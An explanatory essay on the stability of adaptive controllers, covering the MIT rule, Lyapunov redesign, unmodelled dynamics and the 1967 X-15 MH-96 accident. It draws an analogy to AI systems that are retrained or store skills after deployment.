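# Adaptive Control Instability and AI Systems That Keep Learning After Deployment

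## How self-tuning controllers work and how deployed AI systems learn

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters using measurements taken while it runs. Engineers began building them in the 1950s, mainly for fast aircraft, whose behaviour changes too much with speed and altitude for one fixed setting to work. Adaptive controllers now also run ship autopilots, paper machines and cement mills. Their reputation is mixed. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) reviewed a series of designs that had seemed sound but became unstable for unforeseen reasons, and concluded that practising engineers who distrusted the technology had good grounds.

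Some AI products now adjust themselves in a similar way. Their makers release a neural network, watch how people respond to it, and change it accordingly while people are still using it. Control theory has proofs that this kind of self-adjustment is safe under certain conditions, and they apply to an AI product only if it meets those conditions.

### Feedback, and where a fixed controller fails

A car's cruise control holds a set speed. It measures the car's speed and adjusts the throttle to make up for disturbances, mostly changes in the slope of the road, as Murray and Åström explain in *Cruise control* (2019). Control engineers call the car the plant, meaning the system under control, and call the device that adjusts the throttle the controller. The throttle affects the speed, and the speed affects the throttle through the controller. This mutual influence is feedback, and a plant and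 controller connected this way form a closed loop. Unplugging the speed sensor opens the loop, so the throttle stays where it was and the car slows down on the next hill.

A controller with fixed settings is often good enough. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) show a cruise control that sets the throttle from the current speed error and the accumulated past error. With the same settings, it brings cars of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 kg to a new speed in about five seconds.

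Feedback can control a plant that is only roughly understood, but it can also create instability, as when someone turns up a microphone until the loudspeakers howl. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2020) describes a plant whose gain k, the strength with which the output responds to a command, jumps from 1 to 5 halfway through the run. An ordinary linear controller becomes unstable once k passes 2.

For the simplest controller, whose command is the target minus the output, the limit of 2 on k comes from delay. At one frequency, a wave in the command comes out of this plant half a cycle late and k/2 times as large. Subtracting the output from the target turns the wave upside down, which is equivalent to another half cycle of delay, so the wave arrives back in step with itself. It shrinks on each trip round the loop if k is below 2 and grows if k is above 2.

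Real plants change as parts age, sensors drift, or an aircraft climbs into thinner air. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, most applications of adaptive control start when such a change leaves the existing controller in need of retuning. Sometimes the old settings destabilise the plant.

### A second loop around the first

Åström distinguishes several ways to handle a changing plant. Automatic tuning resets the controller on demand. Gain scheduling chooses the settings from a direct measurement of conditions. For example, a cruise control might weigh the car and look up the settings in a table. Adaptation adjusts the settings continuously, using signals the controller already measures. Unlike a look-up table, adaptation creates a second feedback loop, because the settings affect how the car drives, which in turn affects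 the settings.

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the second loop as an outer loop around ordinary feedback. In the car, the inner loop moves the throttle, and the outer loop changes the numbers the inner loop uses to convert speed into a throttle setting.

One of Åström's worked examples is simple enough to stand for the car. Let y be the speed, u the throttle and r the speed the driver asks for. The plant obeys

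dy/dt = −a·y + b·u

where a stands for drag and b for the pull of the engine. Both depend on the car's weight, and the controller knows neither. The designer also writes down a reference model, a simulated car that responds the way the real one should:

dyₘ/dt = −2yₘ + 2r

The controller sets u = θ₁·r − θ₂·y. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, then θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 2 make the real car move exactly like the simulated one. The controller has to find its way there from the error e = y − yₘ alone, and it does so by the rule

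dθ₁/dt = −γ·r·e  and  dθ₂/dt = γ·y·e

where γ, the adaptation gain, sets how fast the parameters change for a given error. Suppose the car is running faster than the model. Then e is positive, θ₁ falls, θ₂ rises, and both changes ease the throttle.

With this rule, the throttle depends on the product θ₂·y, in which both factors vary and each influences the other. This makes the closed loop nonlinear even though the car's equation is linear, so the half-cycle calculation above, which works for linear loops, is no longer enough to determine whether the system is stable.

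### What "stable" can mean

In the precise sense, a resting state is stable if every small enough disturbance leaves the system close to it, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it. In an adaptive system both the output error and the parameters might or might not settle, and so three different promises can go by the name of stability:

- Boundedness: every signal and every parameter stays within some finite limit.
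- Tracking: the error e goes to zero.
- Parameter convergence: the parameters reach their true values, here 4 and 2.

Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, list all three together as the aims of an adaptive controller. A proof may deliver the first two without the third. For the car, take the quantity

V = ½·[e² + (b/γ)·(θ₁ − 4)² + (b/γ)·(θ₂ − 2)²]

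This is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that proves stability if it never increases. Put the update rule into its rate of change and everything cancels except one term:

dV/dt = −2e²

V cannot rise, so the error and the parameters stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the squared error summed over all time is finite. Because e cannot change arbitrarily fast, it must then converge to zero, which establishes tracking. But the right-hand side contains only e, so V stops falling once the error reaches zero, whatever the parameter values are.

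On a long drive at one steady speed, r is constant and the car matches the model whenever θ₁ = θ₂ + 2. The true pair (4, 2) satisfies this equation, but so do infinitely many others, including (3, 1). With (3, 1), the car matches the model until the driver sets a new speed. It then responds more slowly than the model, and the error returns. The equation also holds for pairs with θ₂ below −2, where the inner loop is unstable and any small disturbance grows. In the ideal example, V limits how far the parameters can move, but a real disturbance can push them further while the error stays small.

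Annaswamy and Fradkov consider it a strength that tracking does not depend on parameter convergence, since a controller can keep the plant safe before it has learned the plant's parameters. They add that parameter convergence requires persistent excitation, which means the incoming signals must stay varied enough to determine every parameter. A driver who wants a smooth ride will not supply that variety. They trace this conflict between control and learning to the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that a controller facing an uncertain plant must both probe it and act cautiously. The controller has to balance the two because too much probing degrades control, while too much caution leaves too little information to learn from.

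The proof for the car assumes that the car's equation is right except for the values of a and b, that the road is flat, and that b is positive, so that opening the throttle speeds the car up. If b were negative, the rule would adjust both parameters in the wrong direction, and the harder it corrected, the worse the error would get. More elaborate adaptive controllers need similar prior knowledge, typically how many variables the plant's equations need and in which direction the plant responds to a control input.

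The basic proof also assumes that a and b are constant. It therefore covers only a plant that is unknown but does not change, even though the engineer installed the adaptive controller to handle a changing plant.

### Three time scales

The assumption is usually tolerable because the control loop, the adaptation and the plant change at different speeds. The closed loop of a cruise control responds within seconds, while adaptation might take minutes. The plant changes more slowly still, as the fuel burns off over an afternoon or the engine wears over years. If these rates are far enough apart, an engineer can study the inner loop as though the parameters were frozen, and the adaptation as though the plant were constant. A standard technique called averaging makes this precise for small adaptation gains. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that when the parameters move slowly, rapid fluctuations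 in the signals have little lasting effect on them, so an engineer can replace the fluctuating signals with an average.

Time-scale separation means adapting the controller's parameters much more slowly than the closed loop responds. The proof above doesn't require it, since the proof holds for any positive γ, and Åström ran his example at adaptation gains of 0.2, 1 and 5. Separation helps when the designer's equations leave something out, because slow adaptation gives the neglected behaviour time to settle before the parameters respond to it. The drawback is that the controller adjusts slowly when the plant changes suddenly. If a plant's gain jumps from 1 to 5 and the controller's existing settings fail above 2, the loop is unstable until the adaptation catches up.

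### How an AI system changes after release

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Usually the developer trains the weights, releases the model and leaves them alone. The model is then a fixed controller, and it can fail for the same reason as any other. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, imagine an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, whose job is to compute response times from a cloud service's logs. A routine update renames a field in the logs, and the next day the unchanged agent starts failing because the plant has changed.

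Lin and colleagues divide a deployed system into its weights and its "persistent artifacts", which are the tools, code, memories and other material stored from one task to the next. Here, learning after release means a change to either the weights or the stored material. A model that answers a new question differently only because it has read different text has not learned in this sense.

One way to do this, already in commercial use, is to retrain the weights on how users respond. Cursor does this with its coding model Composer and can release a new version every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score, called the reward. Cognition, which also makes coding agents, retrained its bug-finding agent SWE-check less often. It trained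 several versions in turn, using feedback from trial users inside the company and data on how soon they switched away after starting the tool. In Åström's terms, Cognition was tuning its agent, while Cursor's practice is much closer to adaptation.

Factories retrain models too, though their new data come mostly from machines. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec Software has added a continual-learning feature to its commercial image-recognition software, for production lines whose conditions change. The difficulty in such settings is "forgetting", where training on new data damages what the network could do before. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested remedies on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. Old configurations stayed in operation as new ones arrived, and the volume of sensor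 data made it impractical to keep everything and retrain from scratch. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to alternatives that included plain fine-tuning (further training on the new data alone). The study used industrial records, but any manufacturer with a growing product range will have the same problem.

The weights can also change during a task. In test-time training, the system takes some training steps on the material it is working on and continues with the altered weights. For the log-reading agent, that would mean training on the new log format as soon as it appeared. Lin and colleagues object that such updates are opaque, hard to govern, and risk making the system forget what it learned earlier. Retraining fixes a small local fault, such as a renamed field, by changing weights across a network that also handles everything else the agent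 does.

An agent can also leave its weights unchanged and store what it learns as text or code. It might save a note that the field has a new name, a revised instruction to itself, or a small program, often called a skill, that reads both formats. It starts the next task from this stored material, so it behaves differently with the same weights. Lin and colleagues doubt that accumulating notes works for long, because the store fills with unchecked text. They propose that an agent should test a change before keeping it.

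The paper discusses both routes, training during a task and training on self-written material, as research methods. It is a position paper arguing for a research programme, so it is poor evidence of whether companies use either route in the products they sell. There is firm evidence of commercial use for retraining between releases, at Cursor and in MVTec's software.

### Matching the parts

Adaptive control and machine learning resemble each other most closely in their update rules, which Gaudio and colleagues compare. The basic form is dθ/dt = −γ∇L in adaptive control and θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − γₖ∇L in machine learning. In both, L measures the error, and the parameters θ move opposite to ∇L, the direction in which L rises fastest. One difference is that machine learning usually shrinks the step size γₖ as training goes on. That works for a training run that will end, but a system that has to follow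 a changing world cannot let its steps shrink to zero.

A larger difference is where the error comes from. Ordinary training uses a fixed set of examples, whereas a controller's parameters affect the plant's behaviour, which the controller then measures. An AI system retrained after release is also in a loop, because the retrained model gives different answers, people react to them, and their reactions become training data.

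The table pairs the parts on that basis. This is a working comparison to test against the later cases, and the last column marks where it looks weakest.

| Adaptive control | Learning AI system | Where the match is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Weights, and any notes or skills the agent stores | The car's controller has two parameters; a language model has billions of weights |
| Plant | Users, with their code and other software | Nobody has reliable equations for users |
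| Error | Loss or reward | An error of zero means the job is done; a reward has no such mark |
| Reference model | No settled counterpart | Developers can seldom simulate the ideal response to every user |
| Adaptation gain | Learning rate | How often updates go out, and on how much data, matters as well |
| Known direction of response (b is positive) | A higher reward means a better result for users | The developer designs the reward and can get this wrong |
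| Change in the plant | New users, tasks and software | The AI system may itself cause some of the change |

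## Why the MIT rule became unstable

Most early designers used an adaptation rule that Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 1958 for aircraft autopilots. Åström quotes P. C. Gregory, who complained at the opening of an Air Force symposium in March 1959 that existing flight control systems took too long to develop and could not control the new supersonic aircraft in all conditions. Whitaker's system addressed this by carrying a reference model on board, feeding the pilot's command to both the model and the aircraft, and adjusting the controller to reduce the difference between their responses. Åström calls this the brave era and describes its method as "Develop an idea, hack a system, simulate and fly!" Test flights on an F-101A fighter began in the summer of 1961.

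The formula for the adjustment became known as the MIT rule. It applies gradient descent, which is also used in machine learning, to the squared error. Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, attributed the rule's popularity to its being ready-made, although its basis was heuristic. He added that analyses of quite simple systems had already shown that some inputs could make it unstable. The rule can fail even when it adjusts only one number.

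### Deriving the rule for one unknown gain

Suppose the designer knows how an aircraft's response builds up and settles, but not how strong it is, because the same movement of a control surface has more effect in dense air than in thin. Let r be the pilot's command and kp the unknown gain of the plant. The controller multiplies the command by an adjustable gain kc before passing it on. The outputs of the plant and the reference model are then

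yp = kp·kc·G[r]  and  ym = km·G[r]

where G stands for the known dynamics, km is the gain the designer wants, and both kp and km are positive. The outputs match when kc = km/kp.

With e = yp − ym, gradient descent on e²/2 gives

dkc/dt = −γ·e·(∂e/∂kc)

The derivative ∂e/∂kc equals kp·G[r]. The controller cannot compute it, since kp is unknown, but the reference model already produces a signal of the same shape: kp·G[r] is ym multiplied by the constant kp/km. Absorbing that constant into a new adaptation gain g gives the MIT rule for this problem:

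dkc/dt = −g·(yp − ym)·ym

If the aircraft responds too strongly to a positive command, yp − ym and ym are both positive and kc falls. If it responds too strongly to a negative command, both are negative and kc still falls.

Two simplifications in the derivation can each make the loop unstable. The derivation treats kc as constant when calculating how the error depends on it, although the rule continually changes kc. It also assumes that the plant and the model share the same dynamics G, so that ym can replace the true gradient.

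### A larger command

Take a plant whose dynamics are 1/(s² + as + b). Here s is shorthand for d/dt, so the output obeys

d²yp/dt² + a·dyp/dt + b·yp = kp·kc·r

with a and b positive. For a fixed kc this plant is stable, and the reference model has exactly the same dynamics. The pilot now holds a constant command R. Once the model has settled, ym stays at km·R/b. Differentiating the plant's equation and substituting the MIT rule for dkc/dt leaves an equation for the error alone:

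d³e/dt³ + a·d²e/dt² + b·de/dt + (g·km·kp·R²/b)·e = 0

Under the Routh criterion, a standard test, the solutions of such an equation die away only if the product of the second and third coefficients, ab, exceeds the last one. The loop is therefore unstable once g·km·kp·R²/b exceeds ab.

Let a = b = 1 and g·km·kp = 0.3. With a command of R = 1, the last coefficient is 0.3, which is below the limit of 1, and the error halves about every 2.3 seconds. With R = 2, the coefficient is 1.2, and the error oscillates with a period of about six seconds, growing by roughly 30 per cent each cycle. The plant, the model and the adaptation gain are the same in both cases. The coefficient reaches its limit when R is about 1.83.

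The size of the command, R, affects the adaptation loop's gain twice, because the command multiplies kc at the plant's input and also sets the size of ym, which the rule multiplies by the error. Doubling R therefore quadruples the gain. The plant takes time to respond to a new kc, and meanwhile the rule keeps correcting an error that its earlier corrections were already enough to remove. As a result, kc overshoots, and if R is high enough, each overshoot is larger than the last.

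A smaller g prevents this failure if the designer can put an upper limit on both the command and the unknown kp, but it slows adaptation when the command is small. With g cut to a quarter, R = 2 is as safe as R = 1 was, but at R = 0.2 the last coefficient is only 0.003 and kc takes more than five minutes to get most of the way to its correct value. Error normalisation, a later remedy on Åström's list, divides the correction by a measure of the signal's size, so a large command no longer strengthens the adaptation loop without limit.

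Stability is harder to calculate when the command isn't constant. Åström mapped the stable region for an even simpler plant, 1/(s + 1), under sinusoidal commands, again with a perfect model. The boundary was complicated, and the same adaptation gain could be stable at one frequency and unstable at another, but low gains were stable at every frequency he mapped. As long as the model is right, time-scale separation keeps the MIT rule stable.

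### A plant that lags its model

Real plants have unmodelled dynamics, which are dynamics that the designer's equations leave out, such as actuator delay or fuselage bending. Averaging shows how they affect a slowly adapting controller. The analyst first treats kc as constant and works out the signals that would circulate in the loop. The analyst then averages the product (yp − ym)·ym over a full cycle of those signals and assumes that kc changes at the averaged rate. In Åström's experience, the approximation is often good even at large adaptation gains.

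For the simplest case, let the model respond instantly and the plant respond one second late:

ym(t) = km·r(t)  and  yp(t) = kp·kc·r(t − 1)

Let the command be sin(wt). The average of sin(wt)·sin(w(t − 1)) over a cycle is ½·cos(w), and the average of sin²(wt) is ½. The averaged MIT rule is then

dkc/dt = −(g·km/2)·(kp·cos(w)·kc − km)

The part of the correction that depends on kc, which must lower kc when it is too high, is proportional to cos(w). For slow commands, cos(w) is positive and kc settles, but at the wrong value. At w = 1, it settles at 1.85 times the correct value.

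When w is between 1.57 and 4.71 (commands that repeat every 4 to 1.3 seconds), cos(w) is negative, and the rule raises kc faster as kc grows. At w = 3.14, the plant's output is an inverted version of the model's, so yp is negative when ym is positive. The rule then raises kc as it would for a response that is too weak, which makes the opposite swing larger. Slow adaptation cured the first failure but only delays this one, because the adaptation gain g just multiplies the rate at which kc changes. Reducing g tenfold makes kc take ten times as long to run away.

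The instability comes from the gradient, not the plant, whose output is a delayed copy of a bounded command and so stays bounded for any fixed kc. The true derivative of the error is kp·r(t − 1), which the controller cannot know, so the MIT rule uses the model's output, ym, instead. With the true derivative, the averaged correction would pull kc towards a definite value at every frequency. With ym, once the plant lags the model by more than a quarter of a cycle, the correction on average moves kc in the direction that increases the error.

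Åström's general condition for stability is that the average product of the plant's and the model's responses to the command must be positive. For a sinusoidal command, this means the two responses must differ in phase by less than 90 degrees. When a command mixes several frequencies, stability depends on how much of each it contains. In the one-second example, a slow wave at w = 0.5 contributes its squared amplitude times 0.88 to the average, and a fast wave at w = 3 contributes its squared amplitude times −0.99. The rule therefore fails when the fast wave's amplitude is more than about 94 per cent of the slow wave's. A test flight with gentle manoeuvres could show the adaptation converging, and a rougher flight in the same aircraft could make it unstable. Anderson accordingly describes the failure of the MIT rule as unpredictable.

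### The redesign of the 1960s

During the 1960s several engineers began writing down a Lyapunov function first and deriving the adaptation rule from it, instead of choosing a plausible rule and then checking whether it was stable. Lindorff and Carroll (1972), in *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design*, credit Rang, Shackcloth and Butchart, and Parks with the first such designs.

The idea is easiest to follow for a plant with one variable:

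dx/dt = a·x + u

The controller has to bring x to zero. It does not know the constant a, which may be positive, in which case x grows if left alone. The control is u = −θx, and the adaptation rule is dθ/dt = γx². Together they give

dx/dt = (a − θ)·x

so x shrinks whenever θ is greater than a.

The obvious energy to try is x²/2. Its rate of change is x·dx/dt = (a − θ)·x², which is positive as long as θ is below a. The energy may therefore rise before it falls, and nothing has been proved. The remedy is to add a term for the parameter. Pick any number θ* greater than a and let

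V = x²/2 + (θ − θ*)²/(2γ)

The second term changes at the rate (θ − θ*)·(dθ/dt)/γ, which equals (θ − θ*)·x² under the adaptation rule. Adding the two rates gives

dV/dt = (a − θ)·x² + (θ − θ*)·x² = −(θ* − a)·x²

The terms containing θ cancel, and because θ* exceeds a, V never increases. This cancellation is why γx² was chosen as the adaptation rule. The controller never uses θ*, which appears only in the proof.

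The remaining steps are the same as for the car and show that x and θ stay bounded and that x goes to zero. This holds for every value of a and every positive γ. The MIT rule has no such guarantee. Annaswamy and Fradkov give a similar explanation for the difference, noting that, in hindsight, the squared error that the MIT rule descends is only part of a Lyapunov function.

The same method repairs the first failure. For the second-order plant with the unknown gain, it produces a correction that includes the error's rate of change:

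dkc/dt = −g·(p₁·e + p₂·de/dt)·r

where the Lyapunov calculation fixes p₁ and p₂ so that a·p₂ is greater than p₁. Under a constant command R, the coefficient of de/dt in the error equation now grows with R² as well as the coefficient of e, and it grows fast enough to pass the Routh test for every R. Lindorff and Carroll point out that a larger command still makes such a loop less well damped, even though it cannot make it unstable. The oscillations speed up, and each cycle removes less of the error.

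### What the proof leaves out

A bounded signal can still be very large. In the scalar example, x² + (θ − a)²/γ stays constant, which gives the exact size of the transient. If a = 3 and the system starts at θ = 0 and x = 1, x grows until θ reaches 3, where it peaks at the square root of 1 + 9/γ. The peak is 3.2 when γ = 1 and 30 when γ = 0.01. Slow adaptation fixed the MIT rule's first failure, but here it makes the transient larger, because the plant is unstable until θ reaches a. An aircraft that can survive a tenfold deviation but not a thirtyfold one would not survive the γ = 0.01 case, even though x eventually returns to zero.

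The proof also assumes that nothing disturbs the plant. As early as 1972, Lindorff and Carroll reported that a disturbance could make the adapted gains grow without bound while the tracking error stayed bounded, a problem known as parameter drift.

Unmodelled dynamics undermine the scalar proof in a different way. With the ideal plant, the loop is stable for any θ above a. Suppose the control signal passes through an actuator made of two successive lags, each with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. With a = 3, the loop is then stable only for θ between 3 and 9.8. The adaptation rule does not include this upper limit, and θ can only rise because γx² is never negative. If x starts at 1 and γ = 1, the ideal equations give a final θ of about 6.2, which is within the stable range. If x starts at 7, they give 10.6, at which the loop with the actuator is unstable. Once θ passes 9.8, x oscillates with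 growing amplitude, which raises θ further.

For the problem of the unknown gain, Parks found a version of the redesign that needs no derivative of the error:

dkc/dt = −g·(yp − ym)·r

Avoiding derivatives is practical because differentiating a noisy measurement makes the noise worse. The stable rule differs from the MIT rule only in multiplying the error by the raw command r instead of the model's output ym. Its stability proof requires the model's dynamics to be "strictly positive real", which for a stable model essentially means that its output never lags a sinusoidal input by 90 degrees or more. The plant 1/(s + 1) meets this condition, but the second-order plant of the first failure does not, because its lag exceeds 90 degrees at command frequencies above √b. Extending the guarantee to such plants without measuring derivatives took until about 1980, when several groups published complete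 stability proofs.

With a perfect model, Parks's version looks strictly better than the MIT rule, because no adaptation gain can destabilise it. Åström tested what happens when the model is slightly wrong. His model was 1/(s + 1), and his plant had the same dynamics followed by a lag with a time constant of 1/16 second. The correct value of the adjustable gain was 1.

| Frequency of the command (radians per second) | MIT rule settles at | Redesigned rule settles at |
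|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 1.059 | 21.5 |
| 4.1 | 1.066 | Nowhere: unstable |

Averaging explains the reversal. The MIT rule compares the plant's output with the model's, so only the extra lag matters, and a single lag of this kind never reaches 90 degrees. The redesigned rule compares the plant's output with the command, so the plant's entire lag matters, and it reaches 90 degrees at a frequency of 4. Just below that frequency the average correction is almost zero, which is why the gain settles so far from 1. Åström concluded that analysing only the ideal case can be quite misleading, and that with unmodelled dynamics the redesigned rule works for far fewer inputs than the MIT rule.

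His example uses one adjustable gain and commands chosen to fall on either side of the limit, so it does not show which rule is better for every plant. It does show that the proof's central condition is easily violated. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) made the same point more generally about the strictly positive real condition, which small "parasitic" time constants can violate. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984) distinguishes five ways in which neglected dynamics and bounded disturbances can destabilise an adaptive loop, among them adaptation that is too fast and commands with too much high-frequency content. Rohrs' experiments of the early 1980s made this weakness notorious. The designers of the 1960s had proved stability for the plant in their equations, and the proof did not cover a plant that differed from it by a lag of a sixteenth of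 a second.

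## The X-15 crash of 1967 and the dispute over its cause

On 15 November 1967 the third X-15 rocket plane broke up while returning from high altitude, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Engineers have disagreed ever since about how much the adaptation was to blame. The controller, Honeywell's MH-96, found its gain by trial during the flight. It did not use the MIT rule or any other gradient-based rule, and it had no stability proof.

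### A controller that looked for the edge of stability

A bomber released the X-15 at 45,000 feet. The plane then fired its rocket, coasted almost out of the atmosphere and glided home. Near the top of a high flight, the air was too thin for the tail surfaces to have much effect, but on the way down they became effective again within seconds.

The MH-96 passed the pilot's command through a reference model, a simple lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. It multiplied the difference between the model's turning rate and the aircraft's measured rate by a gain, K, and moved the surfaces accordingly. Suppose the model calls for a steady rate m, the aircraft achieves a rate q, and b is the effect of the surfaces. Then

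q = b·K·(m − q), which gives q = m·bK/(1 + bK)

The aircraft reaches 90 per cent of the required rate when bK = 9 and 95 per cent when bK = 19. The designer therefore doesn't need an accurate value of b, as long as bK is large. In thin air b falls, so K has to rise to keep bK large.

The servos and actuators respond late, however, so above some critical value of K the loop starts to oscillate. The MH-96 used this oscillation to set the gain. A filter picked out the part of the servo signal at the frequency where instability would begin, and a circuit measured its size. A motor lowered K if the oscillation exceeded a preset level and raised it otherwise.

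*Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) describes the system as engineered to work "at the cusp of dynamic instability". That was the intention, but NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that most of the time the gain was not near its critical value.

The circuit could set the gain, K, too low or too high. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some oscillation at the filter's frequency, and the circuit lowered K in response. This was usually harmless, because the aircraft still handled acceptably at minimum gain. Setting K too high was more dangerous. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that a large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation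 the circuit was meant to measure. K then rose past its critical value and the loop became unstable.

### The record before the accident

The MH-96 first flew on the X-15 in December 1961 and made 64 flights before the one that crashed. It reached 354,200 feet. Over the whole programme, NASA counted only two persistent failures that affected its performance, and the pilot noticed one of them.

The MH-96's main benefit came during re-entry. The other two X-15s had fixed-gain dampers, which often left the nose still swinging when strong deceleration began. The MH-96, with its higher gain in thin air, had usually damped most of that motion by then. It also automatically switched the small rocket thrusters used for steering in near-vacuum on and off, and could hold an attitude by itself. In an assessment NASA printed, an X-15 pilot called the aircraft "vastly superior" in ballistic flight and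 re-entry, and no different during the boost or after re-entry.

In a ground simulator, engineers changed the X-15's aerodynamics until nobody could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96 adaptive controller. Thompson and Welsh were less impressed by the actual flights. Pilots rated the adaptive and fixed-gain aircraft about equally except in thin air, and the fixed-gain X-15s had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6.

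There had also been warnings on two earlier flights, when the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In the incident NASA describes in detail, the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above critical, when the pilot made a fairly modest pitch command together with some roll. The horizontal tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and could not move faster than 26 degrees per second. The pitch loop used all of that speed, leaving none for roll control.

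### Flight 3-65

Adams's flight was to reach about 250,000 feet and carry several experiments. One of them, a moving probe in a wingtip pod, had previously flown only at lower altitudes. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the sequence of events in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | Launch at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet the probe's motor begins arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
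| 10:31:28 | Adams reports malfunction lights for the flight-data computer and instruments |
| 10:31:40 | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, banks further than planned, and a slow drift in heading begins |
| 10:32:28 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, which he soon re-engages |
| 10:32:51 | Ground control reports him "over the top" at about 261,000 feet |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to direct control of the thrusters with the left-hand stick |
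| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted 45-degree dive |
| 10:34:37 | The tail surfaces begin oscillating at 26 degrees per second |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

The arcing reached the MH-96 as electrical noise, which lowered its gains. This would have mattered little within the atmosphere. But because a high gain normally meant thin air, the controller also armed the thrusters when the average gain rose to 90 per cent and disarmed them when it fell to 60 per cent. The noise kept the gain down, so the automatic thrusters were off for most of the time the aircraft was above the useful atmosphere. Adams had no indication of this. According to Thompson and Welsh, the thrusters also happened to come back on just before each scheduled manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when he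 tried it.

He had also switched the main attitude indicator to a precision mode used only for certain experiments, and Barshi and colleagues found that his later inputs were consistent with reading it as if it were in its normal mode. He turned the aircraft further and further off its heading, and the automatic thrusters that would have resisted the turn were disarmed. At 10:33:25, ground control told him that he was in "real good shape". At 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways, and the spin began.

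Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* raises the possibility that Adams had played down his susceptibility to vertigo. The accident board recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the boost or the experiments. They gave more weight to his workload and to instruments he could not trust.

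Adams, helped by the aircraft's natural stability, recovered from the spin at about 120,000 feet. During the spin, large commands and fast rotation had masked the signals that normally reduced the gains, and every gain had reached its maximum. The aircraft was now diving, and the gain had to fall quickly because the air at 60,000 feet, where the aircraft broke up, is about 17 times as dense as at 120,000 feet. The gain did not fall, and the tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees until the pitching overloaded the airframe.

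### A simulated failure and a modern replacement

Two groups of engineers later re-examined the accident and attributed it to different causes. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), treated it mainly as a failure of an adaptive controller designed without a stability proof. They simulated an X-15 that could move and rotate in all directions, with a reconstruction of the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface 80 seconds into the flight.

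The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and entered a spinning dive, with a sustained oscillation in the gain system. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

They then replaced the inner control loop. The new design had a fixed controller worked out for ten flight conditions along the planned path, plus an adaptive correction. The correction allowed for saturation. If e is the tracking error and e_Δ is the part of it that arises because a surface has reached its limit, the parameters adapt only to

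e_u = e − e_Δ

This keeps the controller from increasing its parameters in response to an error that further commands cannot remove. With the same 80 per cent loss, the new controller completed the flight almost as well as it did with no fault. Dydek and his co-authors concluded that all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller.

That conclusion goes well beyond the simulation. No record shows that the right tail surface lost 80 per cent of its effect. Thompson and Welsh write that an electrical fault, acting mainly through the gain changer, disarmed the thrusters, and that the pilot then turned the aircraft the wrong way. The simulated aircraft enters the spin through a different sequence of events. The description of the simulation also gives the surfaces a position limit of 30 degrees either way but no speed limit, whereas the real surfaces reached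 their speed limit.

The simulated oscillation may also occur after the model has stopped being accurate. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) shows the oscillation between 250 and 275 seconds, while the 2008 paper suggests that the model may stop being accurate soon after the dive begins, at some point between 250 and 300 seconds.

The replacement measured more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 did, accounted for the coupling between axes and had a better fixed controller underneath. Dydek and colleagues credit all of these along with the adaptive law, so the comparison can't show how much the law contributed. It does show that an adaptive controller can withstand a severe fault of a kind its designers provided for. In their later paper on the accident, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they wrote more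 cautiously that the interaction between controller and aircraft "might have led to" the instability.

### Saturated actuators and structural filters

NASA commissioned its own reanalysis while testing an adaptive controller for a new rocket, the Space Launch System. Barshi and colleagues name two causal factors: management failed to require environmental tests of the experimental equipment, and neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control alerted Adams to the malfunctions. They classify the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain and the design of its adaptive gain control as contributing factors.

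Orr's team used describing-function analysis, a technique from before simulation was readily available, to understand the final oscillation. The method replaces a nonlinear part of the loop with the gain and delay it imposes on a wave of a given size, so that the ordinary stability calculation can be used. In NASA's account of the work, Orr says that designers relying only on simulation might not have found the oscillation.

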